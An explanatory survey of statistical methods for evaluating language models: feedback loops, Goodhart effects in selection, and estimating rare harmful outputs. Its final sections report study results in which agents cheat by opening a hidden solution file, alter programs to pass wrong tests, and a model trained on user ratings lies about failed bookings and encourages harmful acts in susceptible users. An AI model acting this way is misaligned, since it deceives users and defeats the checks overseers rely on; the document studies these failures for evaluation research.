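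Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If a share λ of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is real, each round multiplies the gap between the model's word probabilities and the real ones by λ. With 90% generated text, 22 rounds remove about 90% of the gap, while with 100% the gap never shrinks. If developers also keep all the old text in the pool, the gap shrinks far more slowly. When a tenth of each addition is real, halving the remaining gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

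These calculations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. A finite sample of generated text usually omits the rarest phrases, and a model trained on it may stop producing them. The result is therefore least reassuring about rare events.

### Confidence intervals under feedback

With finite data, each model's parameters contain some sampling error. Once the model is in use, that error affects the next round's data, so the next model inherits part of it. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how the uncertainty accumulates. For a model with one parameter, the variance (scaled by the sample size) follows

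V(t+1) = g²V(t) + s²,

where s² is the new sampling variance and g is the change in the next model for each unit of change in the current one.

In Gao and colleagues' simulation of a lender with strong feedback, g was about 0.57. If g and s² stay constant, the variance settles at s²/(1 − g²), or about 1.5 times s², so the standard error is 22% larger than the usual formula gives. A nominal 95% interval that ignores the inherited error should then contain the right value about 89% of the time. Gao and colleagues found 88.8% after 20 rounds, and 94.7% with their correction.

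A much larger error comes from treating the first retrained model as the final one. After one round, the usual 95% intervals contained that round's target about 95% of the time, but they contained the stable model's parameter in only 82.0% of runs with mild feedback and 4.4% with strong feedback. More data in the first round would lower these last two percentages, because the interval would narrow around the wrong value.

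The third case used a small language model with a fast and a slow mode. A separate program, the router, chose which mode to try on each question and learned from the mode that gave the best of five answers, so its choices affected its training data. One-round intervals contained the stable router in 84.9% of runs.

These intervals describe a model's parameters, so they don't directly give an error bar for its score. They also require an estimate of g and smooth feedback weak enough for retraining to converge. When nobody knows how people respond, the developer has to deploy slightly altered models and compare the resulting data.

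### Selecting the highest score

Developers also compare many candidates and keep the one with the best score, which makes the score a target. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the problem with this. Its best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law overlaps with performative prediction but isn't the same. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a recommended road can fill with cars without anyone trying to manipulate the measure.

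The simplest mathematical version is

proxy score = true value + error.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that the true value a developer gains by choosing ever higher proxy scores depends on the tail of the proxy's error. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is thinner than any exponential, the expected true value rises without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value's tail is sufficiently thinner, the expected true value eventually falls back to the average of an unselected candidate.

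In this numerical example, the true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 1.73 in both columns below, but its distribution is normal in one and heavy-tailed (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) in the other.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, thin-tailed error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
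| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.5 in both cases, and at a score of 3 the heavy-tailed proxy is the better one, so a check on ordinary candidates would not reveal the problem. With the heavy-tailed error, an extreme score is far more likely to come from a large error than from an exceptional true value. Scores of 12 or more also occur about once in 1,500 candidates with the heavy-tailed error, compared with once in a billion with the thin-tailed one.

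El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the effect of selecting for high proxy scores depends on how heavy the true value's tail is relative to that of the proxy's error. If the true value has the heavier tail, extreme scores remain a good guide. If the true value has an upper limit and the error has a Pareto-like tail, the expected true value rises and then falls as selection gets stricter. In this second case, they give a rough limit on how narrowly a developer can safely select. If the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.9, the limit is about the top half. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

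### When the error depends on quality

The thin-tailed guarantee needs independence, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate it. They describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad candidates but erratic for those with true values between −1 and 1. Its errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Extreme scores nevertheless come almost entirely from the middling candidates, so the expected true value levels off instead of rising without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. The calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range, but the objection is the same.)

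*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that a proxy's error is independent of the true value, and studies two cases. When the true value and the error are both normal, selection still works if the true value varies more than the error, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if the error has a variance of 4, the true value a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. In the second case, low-value candidates tend to have large, heavy-tailed errors, and selection drives the true value to its minimum. It does so faster when the error's tail is thinner, so a developer can't judge whether a proxy is safe from tail thickness alone.

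Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. Most of the reward distributions looked thin-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training too hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality explains the conflict.

Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalising the trained model's distance from the original, measured as *KL divergence*. This is weak protection when errors in the score have a heavy tail. If the error in an answer's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. Training that raises their frequency to one in 1,000 adds about 1.5 to the average score, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. For comparison, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the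 Task* (2026) gives a formula by which picking the best of 1,000 answers can produce a divergence of up to 5.9. Kwa and colleagues proved that such low-divergence, high-scoring models exist, but not that training will find them.

### Where tails and feedback meet

Selecting the highest-scoring answer from many can turn a rare failure into the usual result. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulated a system that generates N answers, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward score. A few unsafe answers passed the filter, and their reward errors had a heavier upper tail than those of safe answers. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. When the system chose at random among the accepted answers, the unsafe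 share stayed near its starting level. A failure rate measured before selection may therefore poorly predict the rate afterwards. The effect required the unsafe answers to have a sufficiently favourable error tail, which the simulation assumed.

One remedy is to select less aggressively when the tail of the reward scores appears heavy. *Best-of-Tails*, a method described in *Whether or Where?* (2026), estimates the tail's shape and adjusts how aggressively it selects. Like any fitted tail, the estimate depends on a few extreme scores.

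Feedback affects the error term, which is a model's loss in use minus its test loss. If a developer tests many candidate models on existing data and releases the one with the lowest loss, the error term for that model is R(new, new) − R(old, new), the second bracket from the pre-release comparison. Choosing the best test result therefore favours candidates whose release will make conditions worse for them. If the error terms are heavy-tailed across candidates, the top test score may be almost worthless as a guide to performance in use. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback can itself produce heavy tails, as researchers have argued it does in financial markets.

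El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender system. A user has a true preference, but the user's stated preference drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The pre-release measure has the true preference right but underestimates the drift, because it gives the true preference the weight of 50 past recommendations when the correct weight is 5. They drew 100,000 versions of the recommender, which differed only in how strongly they adjusted to the user's answers. Across these versions, the correlation between the measure and the true goal was 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, but the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal.

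The scoring formula contributes to this result because it gives up to 100,000 points for a single perfect match, which makes extreme values likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems. But it shows that a measure can correlate fairly well with the goal across all candidates and still give a very bad candidate the highest score, even when the measure contains only one mistaken assumption about how users respond.

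## Experiments that estimate rare model outputs

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 answers can't rule out a failure rate as high as one in 330. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure much rarer failures in language models without collecting millions of answers. Their methods measure how close each query comes to a failure, which gives more information than a pass or a fail.

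The *failure probability of a query* is the chance that one sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If this probability is one in 1,000, a tester who asks the query once will record a pass 99.9% of the time, and can't tell that pass from one on a query that never fails. A system's overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all the queries that users send. A failure can therefore be rare because few people send the query, because the model seldom gives the bad answer, or both.

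### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals failures that asking once misses. They used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public safety test, without any special wording to get around a model's safety training. They sent each request to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. From each model, they collected one "greedy" answer, for which the model always picks the most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A second language model graded every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

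| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1 to 56. One harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count, so the 17.9% in the last column is a share of requests, not of answers.

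The number of samples also changed the ranking of the models. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. To see how this can happen, suppose model A fails one time in 10 on a fifth of requests and never on the rest, while model B fails one time in 5,000 on four fifths of requests and never on the rest. With one answer per request, A's failure rate is 2% and B's is 0.016%. With 10,000 answers per request, A fails at least once on 20% of requests and B on 69%. A developer who cares about the total number of harmful answers should prefer B, but one who worries about persistent attackers might prefer A.

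### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating over three million answers per model. *Importance sampling* reduces the number needed by sampling from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the rare event is common. The tester then reweights the results to estimate the event's true probability.

Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After drawing k answers from the proposal, the tester calculates

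estimated failure probability = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the k answers.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) corrects for the oversampling. If the proposal produces an answer 1,000 times as often as the tested model does, each appearance gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average, provided that the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can.

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the proposal gives one in every four, with the same mix of harmful answers. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.25 = 0.0004. A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal will contain about 250 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0004/1,000 = 0.0001, the true rate. A sample of 1,000 answers from the tested model would have about a 90% chance of containing no harmful answers.

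Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also tested the method on sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (making things up), using 20 ordinary queries for each. The advantage over ordinary sampling was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

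The benchmark for these comparisons was only a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers. If 10 of them are harmful, the 95% interval for the failure probability is about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out queries with no harmful answers in the sample, so the comparisons can't confirm their smallest estimates, some of which were far below one in a million.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

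Importance sampling can fail badly if the proposal rarely produces some of the harmful answers. In the example above, suppose 40% of the tested model's harmful answers are of a second kind, which the proposal gives only once in 100,000 attempts. The estimates are still right on average, but a sample of 1,000 will miss this kind 99% of the time. The tester will then get an estimate of about 0.00006, which is 40% too low, and the narrow error bar will leave them with no warning of the error. In the other 1% of samples, a single answer of the second kind will have a weight of 4 and raise the estimate to about 0.004, which is 40 times too high.

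Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They developed a proposal meant to cover the different kinds of failure more evenly, and tested it on over 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently. For events that depended on whether particular words or word fragments appeared, and that had probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used to build the proposal.

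The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event, but not to compare two similar models. Checkable events are also simpler than harmfulness, which requires judging the whole answer.

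In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues using 1,024 samples per run. For three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates over five runs were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. The model's failures were fairly common in these categories, with probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Averaging five runs of 1,024 ordinary samples would have given relative standard errors of at most about 9%, 7% and 28%, so importance sampling was probably less accurate than ordinary sampling here. How many samples it saves depends on how rare the event is and how good the proposal distribution is.

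Liu and colleagues developed a method that needs no proposal distribution. Their program pauses while the tested model is writing many answers at once and groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies those that seem likely to fail and drops some of the others. Suppose 1,000 partial answers each have a weight of 1/1,000, and two look unusually likely to fail. The program might turn those two into 500 copies with a weight of 1/250,000 each, and thin the other 998 to 500 with a weight of about 1/501 each. Both groups keep their total weight, so the final estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

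They tried this on a tiny story-writing model with a failure probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling of 14,336 answers would have found no failure in 84% of runs. Two of the best versions of their method found none in only 3% and 6% of runs, but their estimates still varied between runs by more than the probability itself, and they were only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the three categories of harmful request, the errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, roughly what ordinary sampling would give.

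The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. In one test, Liu and colleagues collected their samples and then lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which made failures over six times as common. Using the old samples, importance sampling underestimated the new probability by 58%, because its proposal had concentrated on the old kind of failure. Three of the four versions of their method were within about 2%. Safety teams revise their definitions of harm fairly often, so reusing samples this way could save a lot of repeated testing.

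### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Even an exact failure probability for every test query gives no direct information about queries outside the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger set. They gave each test query a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

where p is its failure probability. Since p can't exceed 1, it can't keep rising in a straight line, but the score (psi) can, because it has no upper limit. They then fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test,

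ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. In a set of n queries, the highest score should be near the point where S is 1/n, so the forecast is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Here is an example in which the factor is one half:

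| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million (forecast) | About 1 in 3 |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. The forecast would still show that a set of 100,000 queries probably contains one that fails about 10% of the time.

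Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and tested two Claude models and their base versions, which had no safety training. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than sampling and grading whole answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

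Across all test sizes, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten. The baseline's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The baseline did worse because its fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are poor predictors of the extremes.

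The line also gave better forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time.

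Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate the failure probabilities of 7,725 rewordings of the StrongREJECT requests, then used 30% of these estimates to predict the highest probabilities among the rest. The predictions were close, but because the split was random, most requests had rewordings in both parts. The experiment therefore tested prediction on new wordings more than on new requests.

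### Subset simulation

Structural engineers often need to estimate the chance that a building will collapse without observing thousands of collapses. One of their methods, *subset simulation*, expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones, each of which is easy to estimate.

Suppose a tester wants the chance that a random prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which wastes a lot of computing power. The tester draws 1,000 prompts and finds that the longest tenth of the answers exceed 900 tokens. The next step is to make small random changes to those 100 prompts, keeping only changes whose answers still exceed 900 tokens, until there are 1,000 prompts in the new group. The rule for making changes keeps the group representative of all prompts above the threshold. The longest tenth of this group's answers might exceed 2,000 tokens, and in the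 next group the longest tenth might exceed 8,000. If 200 of the 1,000 answers in the last group reach 20,000 tokens, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one prompt in 5,000.

This takes 3,700 answers: 1,000 for the first group and 900 new ones for each of the other three. An ordinary sample of 3,700 would contain no such answer 48% of the time. The tester would need an ordinary sample of about 500,000 answers to get a standard error of 10% of the true value.

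*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten open-weight models and two commercial ones. The method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on models whose internals are secret. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last group reached 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was therefore 0.03%. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%.

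Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. Each group grows from only 100 starting prompts, so its members are related and its effective sample size is below 1,000.

A more basic limitation is that the method needs a measure that rises gradually towards failure. Answer length works well because an answer must pass 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data, where the obvious measure is only yes or no. The search may never find a failure whose trigger is unrelated to the chosen measure.

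Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *SCARCE* by learning the measure from examples. Their program uses a safety grader's internal activity to score how close an answer is to those the grader classifies as unsafe. They calculate that, for a failure probability of one in 100,000, subset simulation needs roughly 100,000 samples, while ordinary sampling needs 10 million for an error of 10%.

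The learned score doesn't match real failures exactly, so Wang and colleagues apply a correction:

probability of failure = probability of a high score × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that score highly. If 2 answers in 10,000 score highly, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%, the corrected failure rate is 3.2 in 10,000.

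On simulated conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was 2.6%. The reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so this result shows only that the estimates matched them within that uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack without remeasuring precision and recall, the error was about 42%. Remeasuring them reduced the error to 2.9%.

Other researchers have borrowed methods from physics and chemistry, where rare events such as chemical reactions pose the same problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to adapt those methods to estimate rare outputs and study their structure. One of its techniques makes a series of small changes to an answer and favours changes that raise a chosen score. When Yang and colleagues tried this technique on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none of them.

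The choice between estimators also depends on how serious each kind of error is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on three very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, a version of subset simulation did best on two models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method could do best because it tends to overestimate. Some common accuracy measures also become infinite when an estimate is exactly zero, as often happens with rare events, so Parulekar and Liu designed one that stays finite.

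### Where to spend repeated tests

A tester with a limited budget has to decide which prompts to repeat many times. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied this choice in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, using 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies. They collected 5 answers to each prompt from two small models, and then a separate set of 150.

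| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |

Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, because the estimation errors on individual prompts largely cancelled out. But they missed about half of the failing prompts for Qwen and over two thirds for Gemma. A developer who wants a list of prompts to fix therefore needs more answers per prompt than one who wants only the overall rate.

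Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a simple program to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, using only the results of the five-answer test. Among prompts that had passed all five times, the 10% with the highest predicted risk contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma. A random 10% would contain about 10%. For Qwen, the much simpler method of choosing the prompts most similar in meaning to those that had already failed worked almost as well.

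Testing the prompts with the highest predicted risk takes little effort and finds more failures. However, about 75% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 81% for Gemma were outside the top 10% of prompts by predicted risk, so a low predicted risk doesn't show that a prompt is safe. The failure rate among the selected prompts also overstates the overall rate, because they were selected for their high predicted risk.

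### Whether the test queries match real ones

All these estimates depend on the choice of queries. Eshra and colleagues used strings of about 40 tokens, drawn from a mathematical distribution based on another model's vocabulary. When they changed the model that supplied the vocabulary, one estimate fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. They describe their figures as controlled reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often failures occur in real use. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts, which suggests that the prompts are not much like ordinary requests.

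Smaller changes, such as rewording a request, can matter even more. Angell and colleagues generated 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated failure probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 on Phi-4, and from zero to 14% on Qwen2.5-7B. The lowest estimates are too small to check, but Angell and colleagues confirmed those for the riskiest rewordings by ordinary sampling. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor measure of the request's overall risk.

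Wang and colleagues handled this uncertainty by explicitly assuming a share of attackers. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and 10% of attacks succeed, the failure rate is one in 10,000. If one user in 100 is an attacker, the rate rises to one in 1,000. The statistical method can't determine the true share of attackers, and real users don't divide neatly into attackers and everyone else. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses more realistic conversations, but Eshra and colleagues note that it loses precision when failures are very rare.

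### Whether the grader is right

Small grading errors can ruin an estimate of a rare failure. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 will then contain about one real failure and ten false alarms, so the estimate will be about 11 times the true rate. Taking more samples or using a better sampling method won't correct this error.

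False alarms matter more when one flagged answer is enough for a query to count as a failure. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 and 10,000 attempts per query, a grader would flag at least one answer to 63% of perfectly safe queries, close to the 63.9% that Angell and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-7B. However, the same grader flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B, which would require an average false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 50,000. False alarms can therefore explain the high figures only if the grader makes many more of them on some models' answers than on others'. This is possible because models write in different styles, but checking it would require people to read a sample of the flagged answers.

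Broadwater and Broadwater checked their grader by having one of them mark 200 answers without seeing its labels. The human and the grader agreed on 80%. By the human's marking, about 19% of the answers the grader flagged were not failures, and the grader missed 24% of the real failures. Some of the hidden failures they reported are therefore probably false alarms, but the grader's mistakes don't easily explain why the prediction program could find them more often than chance.

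### Whether the tail keeps its shape

Forecasts from the highest scores also assume that the line continues beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divided the error of the Jones forecast into three main parts:

forecast − true highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds of query.

The noise comes from having only a few high scores to fit. With the usual choice of ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature, the bending of the tail away from the line, can make the forecast too high or too low. The last part appears when the larger set contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

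Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In the original experiments, where one model had generated all the queries about each substance from the same instruction, only 34% of forecasts were too low.

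A better forecasting formula can't fix this if the common queries contain no information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. Without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method therefore ignores any adjustment meant to raise a query's risk.

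With this safeguard, training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which only tries to lower the risk, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training reduced it by a factor of 15. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model very little reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

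The method needs a large set of realistic queries during training, and Schwarzer and Niekum have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters and on new queries of the same kinds as those used in training. Training a model to lower a risk score can also teach it to lower the score without lowering the risk, an example of Goodhart's law. Their password score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later. They checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The model revealed the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token, and in none after training.

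## Feedback in experiments and in one failed release

Estimates of rare outputs usually treat each answer as a separate draw from the model. In many products, though, a model's outputs affect later ones. An agent's next action depends on the result of its last one. Developers train chatbots on users' reactions, and model-written text ends up in the training data of later models. Researchers have run experiments on each of these loops, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' reactions.

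### Agents that see the results of their actions

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is for. It usually arises in training, but in 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described *in-context reward hacking*, in which the model's parameters stay fixed but the agent sees how its earlier actions scored and adjusts the next ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, mentions agents whose output becomes more and more toxic as they try to increase engagement on social media. A test of only the first post would miss this increase in toxicity.

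*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a related failure on 184 programming problems. Each problem came with a few public tests, which pair an input with the correct output. The researchers swapped the outputs of two of these tests, so a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one public test that its program had failed and could revise the program, up to eight times. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

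| Share of programs that worked | First attempt | After 1 revision | After 2 revisions | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

GPT-5 tended to follow whichever test it had seen last, so it often broke its program after a wrong test and repaired it after a correct one. Claude's errors were more likely to build up, but when all the tests were correct, its score rose with each round of revision. The first attempt is therefore a poor predictor of later ones.

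Some of the changes were crude, such as adding a special rule that 0 is prime to a program for recognising prime numbers because a wrong test required it. More often the model drifted into solving a different problem. "Hacking" may be too strong a word, since a human programmer might also conclude from a failed test that they had misread the task. But the user still ends up with a broken program in place of a working one.

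Training made the small models more vulnerable. After reinforcement learning with correct tests, the number of hacking revisions by Qwen3 8B rose from 229 to 855. The count includes only programs that pass all the correct public tests, so it can rise when a model gets better at programming. That probably explains only part of the increase, because the model's success rate on first attempts rose much less, from 38.7% to 47.0%. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training, the count fell to 85 and the model's score improved slightly over eight revisions.

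Memory can also carry a bad habit from one task to the next. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten games in a row of Wordle, a word-guessing game, while remembering the earlier games. The solution was in a hidden file that the agents could open. Two of the five models tested never opened it. The other three (GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) often started cheating only after several games, and once an agent had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

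Suppose an agent that hasn't yet found such a file has a 5% chance of finding it in each game, and uses it in every game from then on. A one-game test would measure a cheating rate of 5%. By the tenth game, 40% of agents would be cheating, and the average rate over the ten games would be 24%. If the agents had no memory, the rate would stay at 5%.

Roth and colleagues ran only 20 sequences per model, so their exact rates are uncertain. Repeated cheating also doesn't require a change in the agent's goals, because an agent that knows where the file is can open it again. In Roth and colleagues' other experiments, cheating became more common as the games got harder, and forbidding it made it less common but didn't stop it. Short, easy tests are therefore likely to underestimate how often agents cheat.

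Memory also makes retries less useful than independent attempts would be. If an agent succeeds half the time, three independent attempts should produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat an action after seeing it fail, apparently because the failed action was still in the text they were reading. If an agent always repeats its first attempt and always gets the same result, its success rate stays at 50% however many times it tries.

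### Training on users' approval

Companies have good reasons to train on user ratings, which are free and come from the people the product is for. But a model can also raise its ratings by influencing or deceiving the people who give them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users. After each round of training, the updated model had new conversations, and the ratings of those conversations were used in the next round.

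In one setting, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give such answers. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

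Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for such advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users rewarded harmful answers. The text describing those users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the description didn't mention gullibility.

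The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. The public tests lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour, so making them larger might not have helped. Conversations like those used in training would be a better test, but usually only the developer has them.

The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, though it improved scores on the public tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

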